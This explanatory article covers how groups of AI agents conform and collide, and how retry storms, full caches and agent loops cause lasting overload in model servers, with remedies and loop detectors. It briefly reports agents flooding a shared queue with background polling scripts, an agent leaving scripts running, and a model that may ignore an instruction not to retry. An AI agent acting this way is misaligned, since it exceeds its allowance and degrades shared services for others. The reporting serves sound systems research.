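These results come from one small model and one crowding game. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the game in pilot runs until attendance swung, so the experiment can't show how often swings arise without that tuning. Other evidence suggests that seeing others' choices changes what agents do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that agents on every model tested moved away from their independent judgement when they saw current recommendations. Models without built-in reasoning moved 2.4 to 3.2 times as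 far as reasoning models.

### Eighteen agents with the same idea

Anthropic found similar conformity in its August 2026 experiments with groups of Claude agents. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a git branch (a separate line of work) called "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name, although they could have used almost any name.

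When agents could write fiction on any subject, they repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, though they could have talked to each other and divided up the ideas. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. The sixteen agents that all fixed the same bug in the C compiler project had less choice, because the bug blocked all of them.

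The most wasteful example involved a queue. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests. At that speed, a single program would need 22 hours to make that many requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so the number accepted doesn't show how much work the requests prevented.

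Conformity probably explains only part of the flood. If a free slot goes to whoever asks first, each agent gains by asking more often than the others, so a group of very different agents might also flood the queue. Similar agents are more likely to all start at once. Clients that retry at the same time can overload a server in much the same way.

Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and presumably won't all be Claude. This caveat matters because these experiments gave every agent nearly the same context. But Anthropic still expects agents that face the same situation to act more alike than people would.

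### Making identical agents choose differently

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on one task. Two agents had ten steps to take eight targets, choosing at the same time and without communicating. In the dividing version, an agent took a target only if its partner chose a different one. In the meeting version, both had to choose the same target. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B except where the table shows another model. In all but one of the tested pairs, the agents had labels such as "Leader" and "Follower".

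The last row is a calculation for agents that choose uniformly at random among the remaining targets.

| Set-up | Success when dividing | Success when meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, but no advice on using them | 41% | 97% |
| Second agent on Gemma-4-26B | 53% | 99% |
| Second agent on Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 78% |
| Targets listed in reverse for one agent | 95% | 0% |
| Advice to predict the partner's choice | 73% | 87% |
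| Advice to work out a division and use the labels | 99% | 100% |
| The same advice without labels | 13% | 100% |
| Uniform random choice (calculated) | 98% | Almost 0% |

Mixing models helped only a little without other advice. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that different model families shared blind spots when they worked together on code, hiring decisions and peer review.

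In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) reports that mixing models increases overload when there is room for fewer than about half the agents, but the comparison is misleading because the "identical" agents that did best in those conditions ran no language model and were coin flips matched to the capacity. Among groups that could learn from results, the mixed one overloaded a scarce resource less than the identical one, although Johnson calculated the identical group's results instead of running it. The seven mixed agents used tiny models of up to 410 million parameters, so we can't infer much about current models from these results.

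Giving agents different information separates them very effectively. With the reversed lists, each agent probably chose a target near the top of its own list. The same change ruined the meeting version, so it suits only tasks where agents should always spread out.

Random choice works if it is really random, but raising the temperature isn't enough, because differently worded answers can still lead to the same decision. When Yuan and colleagues removed the labels, the agents divided successfully 1% of the time at temperature 0, 13% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) also notes that language model agents struggle to carry out randomised strategies reliably without outside help. Having ordinary software draw the random number is safer.

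A simple random rule can also beat a reasoning model. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11, where each agent chose one of two colours and tried to differ from its neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and update simultaneously, they all switch, and then all switch back. GPT-4.1 and several smaller models never escaped this loop, but OpenAI's o3 did, by learning to wait a turn before switching. A program in which each agent updated its colour with probability 0.3 came closer than o3 to the best possible arrangement on every ring, scoring 75–83% against o3's 58–73%. However, o3 was better at keeping a good arrangement once it had found one.

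**Assigned turns** avoid collisions altogether. For the bar, a rota could split the 100 people into five groups of 20 and send three groups each week, so exactly 60 people go every time. The advantage over random choice grows when there are many places to choose from. Polenakis and colleagues describe a related problem in which each restaurant has one seat, and diners who pick the same restaurant all go hungry. With 100 diners and 100 restaurants, random choice feeds about 37 people on average, while assigning each diner a different restaurant feeds everyone.

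Agents can sometimes work out such an assignment themselves, but they need some difference between them to base it on. In brief trials, GPT-5.1 agents in the colouring task suggested that the agent with the lowest ID should switch while the others stayed.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, gave pairs of copies a single choice and told each copy that the other ran on the same model. When the pair gained by choosing differently, several open models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible result and 0 is the benchmark for independent random choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two agents choosing independently with the same probabilities can't beat that benchmark in such a game, so something must have distinguished Luna's copies, possibly their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

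A rota has drawbacks too. Someone has to keep the list up to date, an agent that doesn't use its turn wastes a place, and an urgent job may have to wait. Polenakis and colleagues propose that the bar raise its prices when it expects a crowd, which would let urgent customers pay to get in. They haven't tested this on language models. If every agent reacts to the new price the same way, they could all stay away and then return together when it falls.

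Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a rota or a limit on requests. It cautions that this depends on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates, and it reports no test of a forum on the queue. Its other experiments give some reason for doubt, since agents that could communicate still built the same projects and defected together. One round of messages did nothing to stop the dining philosophers from deadlocking, but three rounds prevented it. Even a good agreement needs enforcement, because a single agent that goes back to polling 30 times a second gives the others a reason to do the same. The queue's software could prevent this by giving each agent a turn and ignoring extra requests.

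## How do retries and full caches turn a short overload into a lasting one?

Programs retry failed calls because many failures are brief and a second attempt often works. But if a call failed because the server was overloaded, retrying adds to the overload. The agents that polled a queue 30 times a second were trying to get ahead of each other, but retries can flood a server without any such competition.

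### How one request becomes 81 calls

Suppose an agent uses a search tool, and the search server stops answering. Four layers of software can each try again:

1. The network client sends the search up to three times.
2. The tool wrapper, which turns the model's command into a network call, runs the client up to three times.
3. The model reads an error message and decides to use the tool again, also up to three times.
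4. The orchestrator, the program that hands out tasks, gives the failed task to an agent up to three times.

One request can therefore lead to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls, although no layer makes more than three attempts. Three is a common limit. Zhang and Wang's *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Python client makes three attempts by default. A developer who audits the settings will also miss the third layer, because the model decides each time whether to retry and no settings file records that decision.

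The layers stop retrying once a call succeeds, so all 81 calls happen only if the first 80 fail. If each call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls is 1 + p + p² + … + p⁸⁰. This is about 2 calls when half of them fail, 10 when 90% fail and 56 when 99% fail.

The opening example in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) has two layers of retries in front of a service that fails half of its requests. If failures are independent, the load only doubles, because the inner layer usually succeeds and the outer one rarely has to retry. The paper puts the load at about nine times normal, which overstates the danger of a partial failure. But failures during an overload are seldom independent. A server that was too busy a second ago is probably still too busy, which pushes the load towards the worst case.

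Retrying at only one layer would cut that worst case from 81 calls to three. The other layers would pass the failure upwards instead. Most of them are easy to program this way, but the model may ignore an instruction not to retry. A spending cap can also stop the retries, but the calls made before it takes effect will already have reached the server.

### Why an agent's retry costs more than a web request

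A web request is usually small, and a server can often answer it in milliseconds. But each time a model decides to repeat a search, the software has to run the model on the agent's whole context. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replayed coding sessions in which the median prompt was 25,600 tokens long. The 81 searches above involve nine such decisions, so at that length the model would process about 230,000 tokens.

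A server first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the reply one token at a time, which is called decode. It keeps the results of prefill in GPU memory, so if the next call begins with the same text, it only has to process what is new. This is called prefix caching, and it suits agents because 98% of the tokens in Lu and colleagues' prompts had already appeared in the preceding call. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) measured prefill times for a 21,600-token context on an AMD MI300X, a data-centre GPU. Prefill took about 0.15 seconds when the earlier text was in the cache and 2 seconds when it wasn't.

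During an overload, the cache fills up and the server discards old entries to make room. A retry may then have to repeat work the server has already done, even though it sends exactly the same prompt. In Zhang and Wang's overload tests, no retry reused the work done specifically for the earlier attempt. With prompts of about 12,000 tokens, the server could reuse only the 2,000 tokens that every prompt had in common.

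### A hundred callers and a limit of fifteen

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe accidentally causing a retry storm while testing failover, which means switching to a second model provider when the first fails. A hundred simultaneous conversations switched to Google's Gemini, whose free tier accepted 15 requests a minute. Gemini answered a handful and rejected the rest. Every rejected caller waited exactly two seconds and tried again.

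At that pace, 100 callers make up to 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. They stay in step because they all failed at the same moment, the refusals come back almost at once, and each caller always waits the same two seconds before retrying. The attempts eventually used up the machine's network connections, and the proxy (the program that passed calls on to the providers) crashed.

Pandey and Singh write that the constant requests never let the rate limit recover, but this is true only if the provider counts refused requests against the limit. If it doesn't, 15 callers succeed every minute and the last of the hundred gets an answer in about seven minutes, whether or not they all retry at the same time. The crash could have happened whether or not refused requests counted.

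They replaced the fixed wait with exponential backoff and jitter. After attempt number a, counting from zero, a caller waits

min(30, 2ᵃ + u) seconds,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The waits are therefore 1–2 seconds, then 2–3, 4–5, 8–9 and 16–17. The two parts do different jobs. Backoff reduces the number of requests, and jitter spreads them out. With jitter alone, the server would still get thousands of requests a minute, only more evenly. With backoff alone, a hundred callers would still arrive together, only less often.

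The jitter in this formula is weak. It spreads the first round of retries over only one second, and it disappears once the wait reaches 30 seconds, because every caller then waits exactly that long. Picking a random wait between zero and the full backoff would separate the callers much better.

After Pandey and Singh added backoff with jitter and replaced Gemini with Anthropic's Claude as the fallback, 750 failovers finished without a dropped connection. They call backoff with jitter necessary and sufficient, but the result doesn't show that it was sufficient, because they changed the fallback too. Backoff alone probably wouldn't have been enough with Gemini. Each caller made at most five attempts, with waits totaling less than 40 seconds, and Gemini's limit would have let through at most about 30 of the hundred callers in that time.

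*Failure Atlas*, a companion paper by Pandey and Singh (2026), gives different details, including a one-second wait, a simulated provider and a permanent loss of 25% of requests, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The companion paper includes a script that compares fixed waits with backoff on the same simulated provider, which is a fairer test of the remedy. It also notes that providers bill for partial answers, so each wave of retries can cost money even if the application discards every answer.

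### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

Few programs seem to use jitter. Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular open-source Python projects and found 113 retry settings in 23 of them. Only one of these settings randomised the wait, and 31% had no wait. Their search missed many hand-written retry loops, so these figures cover only the kinds of code it could recognise.

Backoff and jitter control when a caller retries. A **retry budget** controls how many retries there can be in total. Zhang and Wang tested a version that follows Google's published guidance:

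1. Count the first attempts and the retries over the past 60 seconds.
2. Allow another retry only if retries stay within 10% of first attempts.
3. Otherwise refuse it and tell the caller how long to wait.

With one layer, the load can then never exceed 1.1 times the first attempts, however many calls fail. Four layers with separate budgets could still raise it to 1.1⁴, or about 1.46 times, which is far below 81 times.

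Mehan and Saluja propose an adaptive budget, B, which starts at 0.2. The program keeps a running average, f, of the share of calls that fail.

1. When a call fails, do not retry if B is zero or the server has reported an overload. A server does so when its queue is more than 80% full or its processor more than 90% busy.
2. Otherwise retry with a probability of B or 1 − f, whichever is smaller. Each retry reduces B by one divided by the normal number of requests per second.
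3. Once a second, halve B if f is above 30% or the server has reported an overload. If f is below 5%, add 0.1 to B, up to the original 0.2.

These rules don't refill the budget while f is between 5% and 30%. At a steady failure rate of 10%, B shrinks by about a tenth every second, so retries almost stop within a minute. This is a problem because retries are good at fixing occasional random failures.

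A **circuit breaker** cuts off traffic altogether:

1. While the breaker is closed, let calls through and track how many fail.
2. If half of them fail, open the breaker and refuse every call for 30 seconds without contacting the server.
3. Then let a test call through. Close the breaker if it succeeds, and open it again if it fails.

The thresholds come from Mehan and Saluja's simulation, and the test call is a common design. Mehan and Saluja note that breakers repeatedly opening and closing can make the load oscillate. Callers whose breakers opened at the same time will also resume calling at the same time, so breakers need jitter too.

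The simulation ran requests through a chain of five services. In the worst scenario, a fault made 60% of requests fail at three of the five. Over the whole run, 55.4% of requests succeeded without retries, but only 41.5% succeeded with three retries, backoff and jitter. The adaptive budget raised the success rate to 54.9% and the circuit breaker did about as well, but neither did better than not retrying.

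Mehan and Saluja's explanation for the harm, that queues filled up, is incomplete. Retries raised the peak load by only 34%, from a normal 500 requests a second to 670, and each service could handle 1,000. Their formula had predicted a load ten times normal. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how much damage retries do in practice.

### Two states at the same load

A retry storm can continue after its cause has ended. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. A server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and then retry, up to three times. In a simulation, arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue was still full and the server was doing almost no useful work.

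The outcome depends on the queue's length. At 10 requests a second, a queue of 90 takes nine seconds to clear, which is exactly how long clients wait.

- If the queue is well below 90, requests get answers in time and nobody retries. The server has half a request a second to spare, so the queue shrinks.
- If it is well above 90, every request times out. Each client makes up to four attempts, which turns 9.5 requests a second into as many as 38, and the queue stays full.

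The system can stay in either state at the same arrival rate, and only its history determines which one it is in. The simple sum leaves out random variation. In Alvaro and colleagues' model and simulation, the tipping point is somewhere between 65 and 100 requests.

Alvaro and colleagues prove that a full queue in their model always drains eventually, but the expected time to drain rises steeply as the queue gets longer. This is why engineers call the failure metastable rather than stable. The standard model of a queue without retries has no metastable state, because the queue either drains or grows depending on whether arrivals exceed capacity.

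*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave the pattern its name in computing, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. It described such failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. On his blog, the engineer Marc Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because these problems were already well known in control systems, health care and operations research. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and, according to Zhang and Wang, found 22 cases at 11 organisations, more than half of them sustained by retries. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combined queueing models, simulators and emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable.

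### Is refusing requests the right remedy?

In Alvaro and colleagues' example, cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second quickly cleared a queue of about 100, which was only just past the tipping point. With a much longer queue, where every request times out and every client makes four attempts, arrivals would have to fall below 2.5 a second before the server could catch up.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that refusing load often treats a symptom. In their model of a retry storm, a server handles 35 requests per step, clients send 30, and a program repeats each unanswered request every four steps. After a large enough surge, retries fill the server's single queue. Many of them repeat requests that the server has already answered, so processing them achieves nothing. The server's useful capacity falls, more requests go unanswered,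 and the resulting retries reduce useful capacity further.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues give each part of the system a number for how far it is from a good state. For the server, this is the number of queued requests beyond what it can handle in one step. A part's actions never raise its own number, but they can raise its neighbour's. They prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires a circle of parts in which each can raise the next one's number. Even with such a circle, the parts may recover, depending on the order in which they do their work. They also report a case on a large gaming platform where the symptom was a constantly oscillating number of active servers rather than overload.

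Their preferred remedy for the retry storm is therefore for the server to keep new requests and retries in separate queues and serve the new requests first. Clients could instead use exponential backoff, though this makes waits longer. In the model, either change removes the failure without rejecting any requests.

The two groups' positions are compatible, because cutting arrivals gets a system out of the bad state and changing the order of work stops the next surge from putting it back there. But separate queues work in the model partly because the client accepts any answer, including one to an earlier attempt. Real clients often close the connection when they give up, so they can't receive a late answer. The server also has to recognise which attempts belong to the same call, and Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's client numbers its retries but doesn't send an identifier for the call.

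### Three tests on model servers

Three groups published experiments on metastable failure in model servers in November 2026. Zhang and Wang studied retries. The other two studied the cache, where the failure can occur without retries. vLLM and SGLang, which appear in the table, are open-source programs for running models. A session is the series of calls that one agent makes for a task.

| | Zhang and Wang | Huang and Liu | Lu and colleagues |
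|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100 | One AMD MI300X | Two H100s; four H200s for the remedy |
| Software and main model | vLLM, Qwen2.5-7B | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | SGLang, Qwen3.6-35B |
| Workload | Single calls of about 12,000 tokens | Artificial sessions of 25 calls, growing from 6,000 to 37,000 tokens | Replayed coding sessions |
| Trigger | 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds | 2.5 times normal arrivals for 5 minutes | Twice normal arrivals for 10 minutes |
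| Without a remedy | No recovery in 12 minutes | No recovery in 70 minutes in most runs | No recovery in an hour |
| Remedy | Limit retries, or attach them to work in progress | Suspend sessions until their contexts fit | Rank sessions, ration the cache and add to it |
| Time to recover | Within 12 minutes | Under 5 minutes for the cache | 103–128 minutes to clear the backlog (simulated) |

### What cancelled attempts leave behind

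When a client gives up, the server may keep computing an answer that nobody will read. Zhang and Wang tested a possible remedy, telling the server to stop. Their clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. Calls arrived at 60% of capacity except during the surge.

Without retries, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge, or six minutes after it if the server cancelled abandoned work. With retries and no cancellation, no call that arrived after the surge got an answer within the 14 minutes allowed, because each call turned into four attempts, which raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. Cancellation raised the share of answered calls to only 13–15%, or 28–38% on two other models, and service didn't recover in any run with retries.

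Timing seems to explain this. Clients gave up after waiting 120 seconds, so the queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts. A new attempt took almost that long to reach the front, and the server typically started on it less than half a second before the client gave up. The server then dropped the attempt, and the client sent the call again to the back of the queue. Attempts that the server later dropped accounted for 79–85% of the prompt tokens it computed. Between a quarter and a half of that wasted work was already running on the GPU when the cancellation arrived, so it couldn't be stopped.

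An operator could easily miss this because vLLM counts a prompt's tokens only when the first token of the reply appears, so its counter left out a third to a half of the work. A program that adds servers when this counter rises might treat the server as having spare capacity.

The size of the surge also mattered. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, every model recovered despite the retries. That surge left a backlog of about 54 seconds, well within the time clients would wait, compared with 182 seconds for the larger surge. If clients waited ten minutes, the backlog would therefore have to be much bigger before the same loop could start.

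The retry budget restored service, but it delivered only 51–54% of the calls that had arrived during the surge, about the same as doing nothing. With **coalescing**, a proxy recognises a retry as the same call and connects it to the attempt that is still running. This delivered all of the calls, a third to a half of them late. It lets late answers reach the caller, which was an assumption of Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model.

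Coalescing doesn't work with immediate cancellation, because a retry then has no running attempt to connect to. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved that. Of the calls that arrived after the surge had passed, a retry budget with cancellation answered 99% within 120 seconds, compared with 89% for coalescing with delayed cancellation. Coalescing is better for an agent that can't continue without an answer, and the budget is better when a late answer is useless to the application.

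### How a full cache keeps sessions open

The working set is the combined context of all open sessions, including those whose agents are waiting for a tool. As long as it fits in the cache, calls are cheap. A surge can start a loop:

1. Extra sessions make the working set larger than the cache.
2. The server discards the contexts that agents have used least recently, including those of agents waiting for a tool.
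3. When such an agent makes its next call, the server has to process its whole context again.
4. The extra work slows every call, so sessions stay open longer.
5. New sessions keep arriving in the meantime, and the working set grows further.

The last step follows from Little's law, under which the average number of open sessions equals the arrival rate times the average session length. If sessions take three times as long and the arrival rate stays the same, three times as many are open on average.

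Huang and Liu tested this with pairs of runs that had identical arrivals, except that one run in each pair also had a five-minute burst. In 9 of 12 pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded. In two pairs both runs did, and in one pair neither did. The share of prompt tokens that came from the cache fell from 95% to about 10%, and throughput fell by about half. The cache had room for about 18 sessions of average length, and by the end more than 100 were open.

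They also ran the server with the cache turned off, at a load it could handle without the cache. The backlog then shrank after the burst, so the burst alone doesn't explain the lasting failure. The two runs that collapsed without a burst did so after 25 and 30 minutes, which suggests that a chance cluster of arrivals can be enough to cause a collapse.

Lu and colleagues found the same loop on a server that does prefill on one GPU and decode on another. After arrivals doubled for ten minutes, the server completed 17 of the following hour's sessions within an acceptable time, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. A one-third rise in arrivals did no lasting damage. The server was using a twelfth of its prefill capacity before the surge, so ordinary measures of load gave little warning.

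The best evidence for the cause comes from another of their tests, in which they added a burst of short sessions. When they terminated all of those sessions at the end of the burst, service recovered within two minutes. When they let the sessions run to completion, the last one finished up to 25 minutes after the burst. By then ordinary sessions had piled up, and they kept accumulating after the burst sessions were gone, until there were 2.4 times as many as in a run without the burst.

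In the model, the number of open sessions, N, changes at the rate λ − D(N), where λ is the arrival rate and D(N) is the rate at which sessions finish. With few sessions, D rises as N rises, but it falls once the working set reaches about twice the size of the cache. The arrival rate can therefore equal D at two values of N. The lower one is stable, and the server returns to it after a small surge. The higher one is unstable, because a single extra session slows the server enough that sessions arrive faster than they finish. N then keeps growing in a runaway loop.

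Going back to normal load doesn't help a server that is past that point. Huang and Liu calculated that a session takes 78 seconds of server time if every call misses the cache. The server can then finish at most 1/78, or about 0.013, sessions a second, but 0.035 were arriving. Arrivals would have to fall by almost two-thirds before the backlog started to shrink. When they tried lower rates on collapsed servers, the backlog stopped growing at somewhere between 0.010 and 0.014 sessions a second. Even at the lowest rate they tried, the cache didn't start working again in the two hours they watched.

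More memory helps but doesn't remove the feedback loop. Huang and Liu added a second, slower cache in ordinary memory, and four of six runs with a burst still collapsed, though later. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a larger cache let a server recover from higher loads, until decode became the bottleneck.

### Why suspending sessions works when refusing new ones does not

Refusing new sessions leaves the old ones in place. In Huang and Liu's recovery tests, collapsed servers had 29–48 open sessions with 421–831 calls still to make between them. At about 0.4 calls a second, the speed after collapse, those calls take between 17 and 35 minutes, and the sessions compete for the cache for nearly all of that time.

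A suspended session makes no calls, so the server can safely discard its context. If enough sessions pause, the rest fit in the cache and their calls become cheap again. Huang and Liu put a program called a gateway in front of the server to do this:

1. Before each call, add up the contexts of all active sessions, plus room for their replies.
2. If the total exceeds 95% of the cache, suspend the session that is about to make the call.
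3. When a call finishes, resume suspended sessions in order, before admitting any new one, as long as the total stays within 75%.

The gap between 75% and 95% provides hysteresis. The table shows what happened when Huang and Liu turned on different controls after a collapse.

| Control | Runs that recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – |
| Refuse new sessions while 16 are active | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
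| Suspend sessions when responses are slow | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Suspend sessions above a fixed number | 7 of 7 | Up to 6 minutes |
| Suspend sessions by total context | 7 of 7 | Under 5 minutes |

The fixed number worked because Huang and Liu had matched it to the length of the sessions. When they switched from short sessions to long ones, the server collapsed with limits of 22 and 34. Limits of 10 and 14 prevented this but made earlier users wait, some for more than ten minutes. The limit on total context avoided both problems.

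Suspension restores efficiency but can't add capacity. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the cache recovered with suspension, but the queue kept growing because sessions arrived slightly faster than a healthy server could finish them. In that situation, an operator has to add servers or turn some sessions away.

### Where the three studies disagree

Lu and colleagues' system, BASIN, never suspends a session after admitting it. It gives each session a fixed priority that favours early and small sessions, limits the predicted total context of admitted sessions, and uses idle decode memory as extra cache. It turns sessions away only if too many keep arriving for a long time. The full version ran only in simulation, but a simpler prototype on four H200s completed 1.2 to 1.7 times as many sessions in acceptable time as the best existing system.

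Lu and colleagues' simulation and Huang and Liu's study both suggest that a collapsed server needs some of its existing sessions to wait, even though their results seem to conflict. When Lu and colleagues turned BASIN on after a collapse, removing its limit on admissions made almost no difference, but removing the priorities from the server's queues cut the number of sessions completed in acceptable time to 36%. A low-priority session waits while others go ahead, which is much like being suspended.

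The recovery times in the first table also measure different things. Huang and Liu's five minutes is the time until the cache worked again, and clearing the queue took another 10 to 30 minutes. Lu and colleagues measured how long the whole backlog took to clear.

In Lu and colleagues' test, terminating the burst sessions restored service because those sessions did not reconnect. Cancelling attempts failed in Zhang and Wang's test because the cancelled attempts were retried.

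The studies also differ in which callers they serve first. Zhang and Wang served the newest calls first, since the oldest callers were about to give up, and saved 93% of the calls that arrived during the surge. Huang and Liu's gateway and BASIN both give priority to sessions that arrived earlier. Serving the newest first suits single calls with a deadline, but with long sessions it would let new sessions push out contexts that the server has already processed.

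None of the three studies combined retries with a full cache, although a real group of agents may well have both. After a collapse, sessions under Huang and Liu's gateway took a median of 11.6 minutes from arrival to completion, compared with 3.8 minutes on a healthy server. Their clients never retried, but a client that times out after 120 seconds would probably treat a long suspension as a failure and send the call again. The gateway would then have to tell clients how long to wait, or match each retry to the call it had already suspended.

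## How can a loop be detected and stopped?

Suspending sessions and limiting retries protect an overloaded server, but agents can loop without overloading one. The two agents that kept changing a port number, for example, would barely affect a server's load. Developers can search the code for possible loops before a run, watch for repetition during it, and set limits that end it even if nobody has noticed a loop.

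### Searching the code before a run

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAL-Scan, a program that reads a project's source code and looks for "infinite agentic loops". These are feedback paths that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. Searching the code for ordinary loop commands would miss many of them, because agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) often create the loop when the program runs. The developer may have declared only that two agents can hand work to each other.

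For example, in a project called Bisheng, a function keeps calling a model as long as the model's output includes a tool request. If the request is for a web search, the function adds the request and a reply to the message history, then sends the longer history back to the model. Nothing limits the number of rounds, so the loop ends only when the model's output has no tool request.

IAL-Scan processes a project in five steps:

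1. It translates the code into a common form that lists model and tool calls, the conditions that keep a loop going, changes to stored data, exits and limits. LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK give their limits different names, for example, but both become the same kind of entry.
2. It builds a graph of these elements, with an arrow wherever one can lead to another. The arrows include hand-offs that happen inside a framework.
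3. It finds sets of elements that can all reach one another along the arrows, since only these can repeat. It keeps a set if the agent can get there from its starting point and if repeating it would make costly calls or enlarge stored data.
4. It checks whether an effective limit covers the whole path. Bisheng's exit doesn't count, because it depends on what the model writes.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and discards those that look harmless.

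The fourth step matters most for groups, where a limit often covers only part of a loop. For example, an agent may be limited to ten turns per attempt, while an evaluator can rerun it any number of times until the result is good enough.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects. The first four steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model cut these to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code and confirmed 68, in 47 projects (0.7% of those scanned). The six false alarms were real loops, but each had a limit that IAL-Scan failed to detect, such as a counter outside the loop.

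The confirmation came from reading code, so it shows that these loops could run without limit, but not whether any did. Only 14 of the 68 loops were agent conversations with no limit on turns. Most of the rest, including 17 retry loops and 16 tool-call loops, can occur with a single agent.

The number of loops that IAL-Scan missed is uncertain. Hou and colleagues found seven missed loops by checking the alerts of two other methods, the coding agent Codex and a model that read the files one at a time. But they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not on the other 6,285. The results of the final step also vary between runs and models. Three runs on the same candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, and three other models kept between 41 and 54.

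IAL-Scan covers eight Python frameworks, and its graph contains only paths that exist in a project's code. In the port dispute, one agent's edit reaches the other through a file. The two agents could be separate programs, each with a sound limit of its own, and the graph would show no path between them. Hou and colleagues also exclude loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the work, such as agents that stay busy without making progress. A search before the run also can't cover scripts that an agent writes during it, like the two that Ash left running.

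### Two test cases for a detector

To catch those loops, software has to watch the agents while they work. Suppose an editor agent wants a paragraph to be simple, and a reviewer agent wants it to mention the limits of the evidence. The editor keeps removing a qualification and the reviewer keeps restoring it, each time in fresh wording:

| Editor's versions | Reviewer's versions |
|---|---|
| The drug cut deaths by a fifth. | The drug cut deaths by a fifth, but only in patients under 60. |
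| Deaths fell by 20% with the drug. | Among patients under 60, deaths fell by 20% with the drug. |
| The drug reduced mortality by 20%. | The drug reduced mortality by 20% in the under-60s. |

A useful detector should flag this dispute but not a third agent that has started a build, the process that turns source code into a working program. The build takes 12 minutes, and the agent checks it once a minute and gets the status "running" every time.

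| Rule | Paragraph dispute | Waiting for the build |
|---|---|---|
| Same call three times in a row | Silent | Fires at the third check |
| Same call and same result four times | Silent | Fires at the fourth check |
| Same call three times within 30 seconds | Silent | Silent |
| Same tool five times with new input and the same result | Fires if each edit returns only "saved" | Silent |
| Nothing on the screen changes for three steps | Silent | Fires at about the third check |
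| File returns to an exact earlier version | Silent | Silent |
| New version closer in meaning to the one two edits back than to the last one | Should fire | Silent |
| No more requirements met after six edits | Fires | Silent |

### Why exact matching misses the dispute

Most loop detectors in open-source agents look for exact repetition. A common method is to hash each tool call, which turns its text into a short code, and compare the codes. Identical calls produce the same code, while a change of even one character almost always produces a different one.

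Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, which is on by default, triggers after three identical calls in a row or when two calls alternate twice. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* also checks results. It triggers when the same action produces the same result four times or an error three times, when an agent sends three messages in a row without progress, or when two action-result pairs alternate for six cycles.

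These rules could catch the port dispute, because agent A makes the same edit and runs the same tests each time. They miss the paragraph dispute, because every edit contains new text. Each agent probably rereads the file before each edit, but those reads are too infrequent to trigger the rule in *loop_detection.go*, from a version of the coding agent Crush. That rule requires the same interaction more than five times in ten steps, and an agent that alternates between reading and editing makes only five reads in that span.

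The same rules would stop the agent that is waiting for its build. Allen Hutchison's *Loop Detection* avoids this by counting only identical calls within 30 seconds. But a model can take a minute over each step, so this rule would also miss a slow loop. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection* has a separate rule for repeated checks that return the same result. The open-source agent OpenClaw also treats such checks separately, according to its changelog, and has a general limit of 30 repeats without progress. But the status of a healthy build can stay the same over many checks, so a rule of this kind still needs a threshold that suits the build.

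A better solution would be for the tool to return an answer only when the build has finished or a time limit has passed. The agent would then make one call instead of twelve, so there would be no repeated calls to detect.

Software can also hash the shared state, such as the file after each edit. This would catch the port dispute even if the agents used a different command each time, because the file returns to an earlier version. The software has to look for a return to an earlier state, not just for an unchanged one. zeptoclaw's *Stuck detection* raises an alert after three unchanged screens, so it would also raise one while an agent watched a build.

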